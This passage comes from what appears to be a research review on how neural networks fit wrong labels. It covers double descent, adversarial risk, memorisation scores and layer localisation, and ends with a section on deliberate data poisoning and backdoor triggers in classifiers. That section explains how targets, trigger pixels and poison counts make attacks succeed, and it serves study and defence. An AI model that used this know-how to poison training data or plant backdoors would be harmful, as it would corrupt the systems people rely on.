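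The smallest networks fitted mostly the correct labels, so their accuracy on the corrupted ones was close to zero. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports similar behaviour on arithmetic, where models below the threshold often gave the true answer for examples with corrupted labels. A wrong label therefore has little effect at its own location in the narrowest networks, but controls the predictions around it in the widest.

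Gamba and colleagues found the same trends in 18-layer ResNets trained with small random shifts and mirror flips of each image, although these networks kept the label less reliably on the most degraded copies. Such training enlarges the wrongly labelled region around a mislabelled image, because it assigns the wrong label to every shifted and flipped copy.

In these measurements, extra width made the boundary smoother and enlarged the affected region around a mislabelled example. They don't show what extra depth would do, because Gamba and colleagues used the same number of layers in all their main networks. According to the calculations for infinitely wide ReLU networks, more layers should have the opposite effect to width and confine a wrong label to a narrower spike. Gamba and colleagues list the role of individual layers as an open problem.

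### How many real images lie in that volume

Past the threshold, test error fell even though the network assigned wrong labels to larger volumes around mislabelled examples. Gamba and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A wide network gets more inputs wrong near mislabelled examples but fewer wrong near correctly labelled ones, and there are four times as many correctly labelled examples.

As an invented example of what this would mean for excess error, suppose a medium-sized network gets 15% of new inputs wrong when the most similar training example is correctly labelled, and 60% when it is mislabelled. For a wide network, the figures are 4% and 90%.

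| Share of wrong labels | Medium network's error | Wide network's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.0% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 21.2% |
| 40% | 33.0% | 38.4% |

The wide network has lower total error at 20% noise. But each percentage point of wrong labels adds 0.86 points to its error and only 0.45 to the medium network's, so by the excess-error definition width has nearly doubled the harm. (The example assumes that wrong labels affect only the inputs closest to them. Near the threshold they also make the rest of the boundary unstable, which would raise the medium network's excess.)

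The findings may also be compatible because the degraded copies are near-duplicates of a training image and, as Gamba and colleagues point out, do not count as new test images. A wide network could give the wrong label to every near-duplicate of a mislabelled dog image while classifying almost all other dogs correctly. The affected region would then be larger in volume but contain hardly any natural data, so the excess error could be small.

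Deciding which explanation is right would require checking whether the test images that a network gets wrong are the ones closest to mislabelled training images. Gamba and colleagues suggest such a test but ran a simpler one, in which they corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and left the other classes alone. Error on test images from the untouched classes still showed double descent. In the corrupted classes the second descent disappeared, although the loss became just as smooth.

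This confirms that smoothness helps only where the labels are right, but it is weak evidence about isolated wrong labels. When four in five labels in a class are wrong and most of those are switched to the same other class, as is usual with asymmetric noise, the wrong label is the local majority, and even an ideal classifier would learn it.

A study of network width provides some support for the idea that isolated wrong labels affect few natural images. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer ResNets over a 32-fold range of widths on CIFAR-10 with 0, 10% and 20% label noise. They then classified each held-out image by a vote among the most similar training images, comparing images by the output of the last hidden layer. The error of this vote fell steadily as width increased, at every noise level, with no peak at the threshold. The disagreement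 between the vote and the network's own prediction, which comes from a final linear layer, did peak at the threshold and fell sharply in wider networks.

In a wide network, predictions on new images largely agree with the majority label among neighbouring training images, so an isolated wrong label is usually outvoted. At the threshold, the hidden layers already group images well, but the final layer makes poor use of the grouping. This is consistent with the argument that shared features resist wrong labels while the end of the network fits them. However, voting itself gives some protection, because the majority label among several neighbours can be correct even when one of them is mislabelled. The experiment also did not measure what happens very close to a mislabelled image, which Gamba and colleagues examined.

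### Heavy noise and the final ascent

In the invented example, the wide network has higher error than the medium one once more than about 27% of labels are wrong. Real networks can behave similarly. Xue and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* that, with enough label noise, test loss rises again in very wide networks after the second descent. They called this the final ascent, which was also the paper's original title.

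The noise level at which the final ascent begins depends on the setting. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the ascent appeared when the noise was asymmetric but not when it was symmetric, as one would expect if wrong labels do most harm where they form a local majority. It also appeared when Xue and colleagues trained on a twentieth of the data, but not when they used half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10. A stronger penalty on large weights made the ascent worse and lowered the noise level at which it began. The same kind of penalty can remove the peak at the interpolation threshold, so a penalty that protects a medium-sized network from wrong labels may harm a very wide one.

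*Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports a final ascent in networks that learn to compress and reconstruct noisy data without labels, so the pattern is not specific to wrong class labels.

The main consequence for depth is that error may rise or fall between two network sizes, depending on whether they lie before the threshold, just past it or far beyond it, and on how much label noise there is. The conditions for a final ascent are absent when only a few labels in a large training set are wrong, so this result gives no reason to expect those labels to harm very large networks.

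### From fitted wrong labels to adversarial examples

All the measurements so far concern unaltered inputs that the network misclassifies. An attacker who can alter inputs slightly at test time can also cause errors by moving nearby inputs into the affected region. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which the network assigns the wrong class to some point within a given distance.

As Sanyal and colleagues showed, this error is large once every small single-class ball of inputs contains a mislabelled example that the network has fitted. Their theorem also gives the number of wrong labels needed. Suppose that B balls of radius ρ together contain a share c of all inputs and that each ball contains at least c/B of them. Each label flips with probability η, and the classifier fits all n noisy labels. If

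ηn ≥ (B/c) × ln(B/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled example, and an attacker who can move inputs by 2ρ can cause an error on at least a share c of them.

The left-hand side is the expected number of wrong labels. If ten balls divide all the data equally and δ = 5%, this number must be at least 10 × ln(200), or about 53. That is 0.1% of 50,000 labels or 0.001% of five million. Even ten wrong labels placed at random will land in about 65% of the balls on average, leaving the same share of all inputs vulnerable, though they might add no measurable error on unaltered inputs.

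Because real images do not fall into ten small balls, Paleka and Sanyal extend the result to any bounded distribution in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. They guarantee that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable once there is enough data. The amount needed depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the data. If MNIST images filled the whole space of possible pixel values and an attacker could change each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of balls would have more than 500 digits.

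Improving the guarantee much would require further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed an example with inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where the training examples are so far apart that an attacker can rarely move a typical input to any of them. In d dimensions, a classifier can then fit 1.01^d noisy examples and remain almost entirely robust. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 19 trillion examples.

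Experiments show a much stronger effect than these guarantees. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a four-layer network. When the pixel noise was weak, examples of a class were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and test error and adversarial error both stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network could tell the mislabelled examples apart and fitted them. Over a range of flip rates, test error then stayed close to zero while adversarial error rose sharply. In the network's last hidden layer, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class.

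On full MNIST, with a six-layer convolutional network, adversarial error also rose much faster with label noise than test error did. The general theorem needs far more than MNIST's roughly 50,000 examples to apply, so Paleka and Sanyal conclude that something about how networks fit wrong labels must increase the vulnerability. The large volumes that Gamba and colleagues measured are a plausible explanation, because a larger affected region is easier to reach.

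The type of label noise also affects robustness to adversarial attacks. Paleka and Sanyal trained 34-layer ResNets on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on clean labels, whereas uniform label flips at the same rate made networks clearly more vulnerable. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them, so an attacker starting from a typical image would find it harder to reach a mislabelled one.

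One defence is to train on adversarial examples, which discourages a network from fitting isolated wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, then trained one network this way and another normally. The normal network fitted every training label. The adversarially trained network missed 997, of which 994 were random labels. About 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would have been wrong, so this network still fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

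If extra layers shrank the affected region without removing it, clean error and adversarial error could respond very differently. Take inputs on a line and a mislabelled example whose label controls everything within 0.5 of it. An attacker who can move inputs by 2 can cause errors within 2.5. If a deeper network reduces the controlled distance to 0.05, the excess error falls by 90%, but the attacker can still cause errors within 2.05, a reduction of only 18%. In many dimensions, volume depends much more strongly on distance, so the proportional reduction could be larger. But as long as the network fits the wrong label, every input within the attacker's reach of that example stays vulnerable, whatever the depth. (A very narrow spike may still be hard to find in practice, since most attacks follow the slope of the loss.)

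Depth could shrink the region that causes clean error while enlarging the region that attackers can exploit. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a two-dimensional plane. Around each wrong label, the classifier's wrong region is shaped like a T, with a narrow stem that meets the line at the mislabelled example and a wide bar just above it. Natural inputs lie on the line and almost never hit a stem, so clean error is close to zero. An attacker only has to push an input slightly upwards into the bar. If the line is 100 units long and each of five wrong labels has a bar 15 units wide, up to 75% of inputs are vulnerable. With stems alone and an attacker who can move inputs by one unit, at most 10% are. Tests on natural images measure only the stems, and none of these studies compared the bars in shallow and deep networks trained on the same wrong labels.

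## Which networks and which layers memorise wrong labels

A network may output a wrong label for a training image because it memorised that label, or because it would have made the same mistake without ever seeing the image. To distinguish the two cases, one can train the network many times with the image and many times without it. The memorisation score, which Vitaly Feldman proposed, is the difference between the results. For an example with input x and label y in a training set S,

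score = P(output at x is y after training on S) − P(output at x is y after training on S without the example).

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If 95% of models trained with the example predict its label, compared with 5% of models trained without it, the score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

In a network that interpolates, the first term is 1 for every example. The second term is usually small for a wrong label, because the other examples of the true class lead the network to predict a different label. Most isolated wrong labels therefore get a high score in any interpolating network, shallow or deep.

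### Storage and expression

The score depends only on predictions at x, so a high score for a wrong label shows that the network memorised the label but doesn't show how large a region the label affects.

Nikolaou treats these as two separate quantities. Storage is the information that a trained model keeps about its training labels, beyond what the inputs already reveal. If H is the average uncertainty about a label once the input is known, every model that interpolates n labels stores exactly nH bits of label noise. In the toy problem from the first section, H is 0.595 bits and n is 4,096, so all five learning methods store about 2,437 bits, although their error above the best achievable differs by a factor of more than 100. The theorem holds for any architecture, so a shallow and a deep network that interpolate the same noisy labels store the same amount of noise. Depth can only change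 how that noise affects predictions on new inputs.

Expression is the part that affects predictions on those new inputs. Nikolaou measures it by retraining on fresh training sets and computing the entropy of the predictions at a given input. The entropy is zero if every run predicts the same class, 0.29 bits if 5% of runs depart from the majority, and 1 bit if two classes are equally common. In the toy problem, expression averages 0.642 bits for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.007 for the look-up-table method. Nikolaou compares the two methods to students who have memorised an answer key with typos in it. Given a new question, the first student copies the closest memorised answer, including any typo, while the second works the answer out.

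The memorisation score would be higher for the look-up-table method than for the nearest-neighbour rule, even though the look-up-table method does far less harm. Labels in the toy problem flip with probability 10% or 20%, depending on the informative feature. If we remove a mislabelled example, the nearest-neighbour rule will still output its wrong label roughly 10% to 20% of the time, because the next-closest example may be mislabelled too. Its score for wrong labels is therefore about 0.8 to 0.9. The look-up-table method almost never outputs the wrong label once the example is removed, so its score is close to 1.

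Expression is a limited measure of harm from corrupted labels. A network that is unstable even on clean labels will have high expression, so, as with excess error, expression needs to be compared with and without the wrong labels. It also misses systematic harm. If an attacker flips every label in one region of the input space, each retrained network may give the same wrong answer there, in which case expression will be zero.

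### Unseen images after training on random labels

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks, each from different starting weights, on the same CIFAR-10 images with the same entirely random labels. The networks eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images. As training went on, they became more confident on test images but disagreed more with one another, and their accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set.

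If the networks had all measured similarity the same way and copied the label of the closest training image, they would have agreed on test images as well. Attri and Guth also report that, across starting weights, the class predicted for test images was uniformly distributed. If this holds for each image separately, we could not use the 50,000 training labels to guess a network's prediction on a new image better than chance unless we also knew the network's starting weights.

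The networks also did not store each label independently. Attri and Guth found that reaching 95% training accuracy on n randomly labelled images took about 34.7 + 75,000/n passes through the data, or 59 passes for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000. They do not establish the mechanism. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of 75,000 image presentations plus about 35 per image, so the early stage of training may simply take a fixed number of presentations, which means fewer per image when the training set is larger.

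We cannot expect this much disagreement when only a few labels are wrong, because the correct ones would keep most predictions the same from run to run. But the result suggests that a wrong label can affect different regions in different training runs, so a map of the boundary from a single run may be misleading. Attri and Guth varied the width of their networks but not the depth.

### Memorisation scores from 8 to 110 layers

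In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) measured memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 for ResNets with 8, 14, 20, 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers. Leaving out each of the 50,000 training images in turn would have required too many training runs, so they used an estimator from Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). For each depth, they trained networks on 400 random subsets, each containing 70% of the images. Each image is therefore in about 280 subsets and missing from about 120. Its estimated score is how much more often the networks trained with it output its label than the networks trained without it.

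The average score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. By that point the networks fitted nearly all their training labels, so the first term of the score could not rise further. The second term kept rising, because deeper networks were better at predicting the labels of images they had not seen. On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues used MobileNets of increasing size. None of these networks fitted all the labels, and the average score kept rising with size.

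As depth increased, more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1, which the average does not show. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed with depth, ignoring changes below a chosen threshold.

| Change in score with depth | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% |
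| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

According to the abstract, larger models memorise most examples less, but these counts do not support that. Even including the images whose scores rose and then fell, the total is 46% at the lower threshold and 29% at the higher one. Some of the changes just above the thresholds are also probably chance, because with 280 runs against 120, the standard error of a single score can reach 0.05.

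Images whose scores increased with depth were often ambiguous or mislabelled. One, labelled "sunflower", also contained a bee. After looking at examples, Lukasik and colleagues judged that when the 110-layer network disagreed with such labels, its answers were arguably no less reasonable than the labels. They did not add wrong labels on purpose, so they could not count how many mislabelled images had scores that rose or fell with depth.

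The formula suggests that higher scores in deeper networks need not mean that those networks are more vulnerable to wrong labels. Once networks fit every label, a score can increase only if the second term falls. Suppose that, without a certain mislabelled image in the training set, a 20-layer network outputs the wrong label in 30% of runs and a 110-layer network does so in 5%. If both always fit the label when the image is present, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.95 because the deeper network is better at recognising the true class. The score does not measure whether the wrong label, once memorised, causes errors on more or fewer of the surrounding inputs.

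We also cannot attribute the split to depth alone. The deeper ResNets had more parameters, and Lukasik and colleagues found the same growing split when they made networks wider instead.

What a network memorises depends on its training targets as well as its size. In distillation, a smaller network learns to match the output scores of a larger one instead of the original labels. Lukasik and colleagues distilled a 110-layer ResNet into a 32-layer one. Of the images whose memorisation scores fell compared with ordinary training, 97% were of the type whose scores increase with depth, although that type made up only 17.5% of all images. Test accuracy also improved. A network can therefore memorise fewer doubtful labels with the same number of layers.

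### Estimating one example's influence

The same comparison can also measure how much including a particular training example raises the probability of a prediction on a test image. Feldman and Zhang used such comparisons to find test images that a network classifies correctly largely because it memorised one training example. Repeating this with mislabelled examples in networks of several depths would measure how far the effect of a wrong label spreads to other inputs. However, it would need hundreds of training runs per depth, and with 400 runs it could miss a change in probability smaller than about 0.1.

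Influence functions avoid retraining. Let ℓ(z) be the training loss on example z, and let H now be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Removing z from n training examples changes the network's output f at another input x′ by approximately

(1/n) × ∇f(x′) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ again denotes derivatives with respect to the weights. The last factor, ∇ℓ(z), gives the direction in which the example was pushing the weights. The inverse of H converts the removal of that push into a movement of the weights, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The first derivative, ∇f(x′), converts the movement into a change in the output. To estimate the effect of correcting a label rather than deleting the example, one replaces ∇ℓ(z) with the difference between its values for the wrong label and the right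 one.

The approximation assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that removing one example moves the weights only slightly. A small model with a penalty on large weights can meet these conditions, but a large network usually has many directions in which the loss is almost flat. If the curvature in one of them is 0.001, inverting it multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1,000, and a small error in the curvature becomes a large error in the estimate. Researchers often add a constant to the curvature to keep the result stable, but the estimate then depends on the constant. Interpolation causes a further problem because, with the usual classification loss, ∇ℓ(z) is almost zero for any label the network has fitted confidently. The formula may then predict that removing the example changes nothing, even though the network could revert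 to the true class at that point.

Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with actual retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. This makes influence functions particularly unsuitable for our question, because their error changes with depth. If the estimated influence of a wrong label were half as large in a 50-layer network as in a 5-layer one, we couldn't tell whether depth had limited the label's effect or the estimate had failed.

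### The layer at which classes separate

Another approach is to find the layer at which a trained network starts to group a mislabelled image with its assigned class. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured something close to this. At each layer, they averaged the features of all training images with the same label and assigned every training image to the class with the nearest average. They defined a network's effective depth as the first layer at which this rule's error rate on the training labels, including the corrupted ones, is no higher than a chosen threshold.

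The experiments used ten-layer convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, with an allowed error of 2%, effective depth was 5 with clean labels and 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. On MNIST, with an allowed error of 1%, it was 5 with clean labels and 10, the last layer, when 2% were random.

The choice of threshold exaggerates the MNIST result. With ten classes, randomising 2% of labels makes about 1.8% of them wrong. A layer that grouped every image by its true class would mismatch all of those wrong labels and so exceed the 1% limit. Effective depth therefore has to move to a layer that has fitted many of the wrong labels, even if the earlier layers group images exactly as before.

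With 25% random labels on CIFAR-10, about 22.5% of the labels are wrong, so a layer with at most 2% error must have grouped more than nine in ten of the wrongly labelled images with their assigned classes. If the effective depth is 6, the network had fitted most of its wrong labels several layers before the last. The MNIST network may have needed all ten layers because it had only 50 channels per layer, compared with 400 for CIFAR-10.

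Galanti and colleagues found that, with clean labels, effective depth (the layer at which the classes separate) hardly changed with further layers once CIFAR-10 networks had eight or more hidden layers. If wrong labels behave similarly, the network would fit them before the extra layers, which might then neither reduce nor amplify the harm. This remains a conjecture, because all the corrupted-label experiments they describe on CIFAR-10 and MNIST used ten layers.

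Galanti and colleagues also noticed that the nearest-average rule, applied at intermediate layers, tended to be more resilient to corrupted labels than the full network. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reported that the layers of networks that have memorised wrong labels still contain enough information to predict true labels well, without any change to the trained weights. A network's predictions can therefore be less accurate than its internal features would allow, much as Göring and colleagues found near the interpolation threshold.

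### Late layers or a few scattered units

The best-known claim about where memorisation happens comes from Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. They shuffled the labels of some of the training images and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the classes using each layer's features. For the images with shuffled labels, they measured this twice, once with the labels used in training and once with the true ones.

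In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the early layers grouped mislabelled images by their true class even after the network had memorised the shuffled labels. The grouping switched abruptly to the assigned labels in the last few layers. Early in training, before it memorised the wrong labels, the network had classified many of these images as their true class.

Stephenson and colleagues then rewound the fully trained network one layer at a time, replacing that layer's weights with weights saved earlier in training. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), rewinding the final convolutional layer brought test accuracy close to that of a network stopped early. The survey also reports that the deep layers of networks trained to memorise resemble one another less than those of networks that generalise. Both findings fit the idea that early layers hold shared features and late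 layers hold exceptions.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues challenged this account in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They mislabelled 10% of the training images and trained a 9-layer ResNet, a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, which is a different type of image network. They tested the question in several ways, and some of the results are more informative than others.

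First, they measured how strongly correct and wrong labels pushed on the weights of each layer. The wrong labels made up only a tenth of the data, but they pushed about as hard as all the correct ones together, in nearly the opposite direction. No layer stood out. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would see the same pattern wherever the network stored the wrong labels. Late in training, the total push on each layer is small, so any two large pushes that make up that total must be about equal and opposite.

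Rewinding, which restores a layer's weights from earlier in training, gave a more direct test. Accuracy on the wrong labels was below 20% until the 30th of 50 epochs. Restoring the last layers' weights from before that point had little effect, though it should have erased most of the wrong labels if those layers had memorised them. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures and were similar to those that mattered for correctly labelled images.

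Maini and colleagues reset one layer of the 9-layer ResNet to its starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The rest of the network must have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels. For example, if earlier layers had already grouped a cat mislabelled as a dog with the real dogs, a final layer retrained on clean data would also label it a dog.

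These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Stephenson and colleagues looked for the layer at which a wrong label becomes visible in the features, while Maini and colleagues looked for weights that the network needs. A shift in an early layer could be too small to detect there but grow over the following layers until it changes the predicted class. The studies also used different networks, and information can bypass a rewound layer in a ResNet but not in VGG-16. The CIFAR-10 result from Galanti and colleagues suggests a third possibility, that the network fits the labels in its middle layers and later layers pass the result on.

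Maini and colleagues also switched off the individual units that mattered most for one image, one after another, until the prediction changed. For a mislabelled image, this often took only about five units or channels, roughly a third as many as for a correctly labelled one, and these were scattered over several layers. A network's memory of a wrong label is therefore fairly easy to disrupt. However, this count does not measure how many other images those units affect.

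In their last experiment, Maini and colleagues controlled where the network memorised wrong labels. Most units were always active during training, but each image also had a few units that were active only when the network trained on that image. The network could use these units to fit the wrong labels, and the researchers switched them off after training. On CIFAR-10, this cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 99% to 3%, with only a minor loss on correctly labelled training images. The method adds no layers, so a network of a given depth can store the same wrong labels in a form that affects its predictions or in one that is easy to remove. *FairDropout* (2025) has since adapted the method to networks that rely on misleading cues in the data.

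## Deliberately poisoned data in classifiers and language models

Most of the wrong labels in the experiments so far were placed at random, so they were spread across the training set and each usually had many correctly labelled neighbours. An attacker can choose which images to mislabel. Suppose a classifier gives a new image the majority label among the 15 training images most similar to it. If ten of 50,000 training labels are wrong at random, eight of them will practically never fall in the same group of 15, but an attacker can change the predicted class of a chosen image by putting eight wrong labels in its group.

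The same number of corrupted labels has more effect when they are concentrated in a single class, and more still when they are tied to a backdoor trigger. Ten labels are 0.02% of 50,000 but 0.2% of a class with 5,000 images. If no clean image contains the trigger, the network learns about it only from the ten poisoned images. What an attacker can do therefore depends much less on the overall share of corrupted data than on the share among training examples that the network treats as similar, and depth can change which examples those are.

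### Chosen examples against small classifiers

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison of deliberate and random corruption in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They trained classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and added ten poisoned images, about 1% of the total, which an optimisation procedure had altered to do as much damage as possible.

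The poison raised the test error of logistic regression, a model without hidden layers, from 2% to 4.3%. Ten images with randomly flipped labels raised it only to 2.1%. Each percentage point of corrupted data therefore added about 2.3 percentage points of error with the poison and 0.1 with the random flips.

A convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters was less affected. The optimised poison raised its error slightly but not significantly, and random label flips had no substantial effect. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seem more resilient in this simple case, and they called the experiment a proof of concept.

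The attack on the deep network may also have been weak. The poisoned images made for logistic regression were visibly altered, while those made for the convolutional network looked the same as the originals. The search may have found little that was more harmful than an ordinary wrong label, which would not rule out a more damaging attack. The two models also differ in their filters and capacity, so even the strongest possible attack would not have isolated the effect of depth.

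In the same paper, tests on spam and ransomware detection come closer to measuring the effect of adding a single layer. They compared linear classifiers with a network that had one hidden layer of ten units, using 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned ones. On spam, when poison made up 15% of the training data, error reached 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network. These are total errors, so part of the gap may have existed without any poison. On ransomware, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

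Poison made for one model often failed against another. Images optimised against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and images optimised against the convolutional network hurt logistic regression about as much as random flips did. This makes depths hard to compare, because if every network trains on the same poisoned images, the one they were designed for will probably look weakest. Designing new poison for each depth avoids that problem, but the optimisation may work less well against deep networks, which would then look safer than they are.

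Muñoz-González and colleagues also tried to make a logistic regression classifier for all ten digits misread 8s as 3s by adding up to 40 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones. Error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the other digits were hardly affected. If a tenth of the test images are 8s, average error rises by only about three percentage points, or 0.8 points for each percentage point of poison. That ratio would be ordinary for random label noise, so average error obscures the much larger effect on 8s.

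### Flipped labels in malware detection

A more recent comparison seems to reverse the ranking. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families. A multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network, withstood flipped labels best. A support vector machine, a classic method, was slightly less accurate at every noise level, but its accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were flipped. A convolutional network and MobileNet, a compact image network, lost accuracy at much lower noise levels.

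However, the models received different inputs. For the perceptron, Bhargava and Stamp described each program by how often it used each machine instruction, giving less weight to instructions that are common across programs. For the convolutional networks, they gave every instruction a number and arranged each program's first 4,096 instructions as a 64-by-64 image. Convolutional filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but in these images vertical neighbours are 64 instructions apart, and similar pixel values may represent unrelated instructions. A network is more likely to memorise individual labels when general patterns are hard to find.

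Training a perceptron on the images, or a one-dimensional convolutional network on the instruction sequences, would have helped separate the two explanations. Inputs alone do not explain the differences in robustness, because a random forest used the same features as the perceptron and was the least robust model. But the experiment does not show that the convolutional networks' weakness came from their layers.

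Bhargava and Stamp also flipped labels at random, from 10% to 100% of each class, rather than flipping a few chosen ones. With seven classes and uniform flips, an ideal classifier can tolerate a wrong-label rate of up to 6/7, or about 86%. If the perceptron's error had risen one for one with the noise, as in typical interpolating networks, it would have lost about 60 points of accuracy at a 60% flip rate. Its accuracy fell by less than that, so it must have been averaging over many labels, and the experiment mostly measures resistance to heavy random noise. The procedure is also somewhat unclear, because the paper's introduction describes flips in the test set and its experimental section describes flips in the training set.

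### Some targets are much easier than others

An attacker may want a network to misclassify only one particular photograph. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the success of such an attack depends on the photograph. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and tried to make an 18-layer ResNet assign each one to each of the nine other classes. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, and they ran every attack on eight networks with different starting weights.

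The attacks had an average success rate of 78.94%, but few had a rate close to that. For about 59% of the 900 combinations of image and class, the attack succeeded in all eight networks, while for 17% it succeeded in three or fewer.

To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs each and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly across all epochs. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images that networks classified correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time on the 50 they classified correctly least often. A network's final confidence did not reliably predict vulnerability. In one comparison, images with an average confidence of 99.99% were about twice as easy to poison as images with an average of 99.85%, because networks had classified the first group correctly less often during training.

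The contrast is sharp partly because it is between extreme cases. For 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between steadiness and attack success was only −0.14. The pattern also did not hold on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned those classes well enough for steadiness to mean much.

If extra layers make a network classify more images consistently, they could reduce the success of targeted attacks without changing how the network handles a poisoned example. They could also increase it on images that a deeper network classifies less consistently. A comparison of depths would therefore need the same targets at each depth and the full spread of success rates. Xu and colleagues confirmed their main pattern on the 13-layer VGG-13 but did not vary depth within one design.

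The attacker in these attacks also left the training labels correct, making only small changes to the images. A network could therefore misclassify the target without fitting any wrong labels. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, and a network's resistance to wrong labels would not necessarily protect it.

### Backdoors and spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, linked backdoors to capacity that ordinary data leave unused. They considered groups of inputs that practically never occur in natural data, and defined the memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers as the largest number of such groups it can label arbitrarily without changing its predictions on natural inputs. They showed that this capacity determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable to backdoors.

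Suppose a linear classifier takes images as input, and one corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every natural image. The weight on that pixel is multiplied by zero, so it can take any value without affecting predictions on natural images. An attacker can add mislabelled images with the pixel lit, so that training raises the weight enough to outweigh all the other pixels. This trigger would not work if the classifier ignored the corner pixel.

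Adding layers or units can give a network spare capacity. But a network that can fit random labels on its whole training set already has plenty, so adding a layer would not change it from safe to vulnerable. The theory concerns which classifiers exist and does not cover how readily gradient descent finds the one with the backdoor at different depths.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculated the effect of a given number of poisoned examples, using a method with a fixed kernel and a penalty on large weights. The m poisoned examples are almost identical and share a label y, and clean examples have negligible influence on the input that contains the trigger. The poison then changes the score at that input by

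k₀ × y × m / (nλ + km),

where n is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the penalty, k₀ is the kernel value between the input and the poisoned examples, and k is the poisoned examples' kernel value with one another. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off at k₀y/k.

Under this formula, whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data depends on how the penalty λ changes with dataset size. Half the maximum effect requires m = nλ/k poisoned examples. With k = 1 and λ fixed at 0.001, that is 50 for 50,000 training examples and 500 for 500,000, so the attacker needs a constant share. If λ falls in inverse proportion to dataset size, nλ stays at 50, and 50 poisoned examples are enough at any size. As λ approaches zero, the model interpolates, and a single poisoned example has the full effect.

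Depth affects the formula only by changing the kernel values. In the infinitely wide ReLU networks described earlier, an input with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a poisoned example has a k₀/k of 0.84 with one hidden layer and 0.56 with ten. Based on the formula alone, depth would weaken the poison's effect on inputs that resemble the poisoned examples but don't match them. But clean images also resemble those inputs, so the assumption that clean images have negligible influence is doubtful for these networks.

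Granziol also proves the trade-off in the paper's title, for a defence that penalises networks whose loss changes steeply when the input changes. In the kernel model, a stronger penalty weakens the kind of poison in the formula, but it always reduces the effective number of adjustable parameters and worsens the fit to the training labels. The theorem covers only this defence, so it doesn't show that every way of reducing capacity protects a network, or that a shallower network would be safer.

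The experiments with deep networks used one 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Stronger penalties reduced both the backdoor's success and clean accuracy, as the theory predicts. With 1% of the data poisoned, the trigger hardly changed an image's pixels but shifted its representation in the last hidden layer towards the attacker's class. By that layer, the network had turned a small visual difference into a large one, which fits the idea that late layers hold exceptions. But Granziol examined only that layer and trained no shallower network for comparison.

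### Larger language models and the same poison

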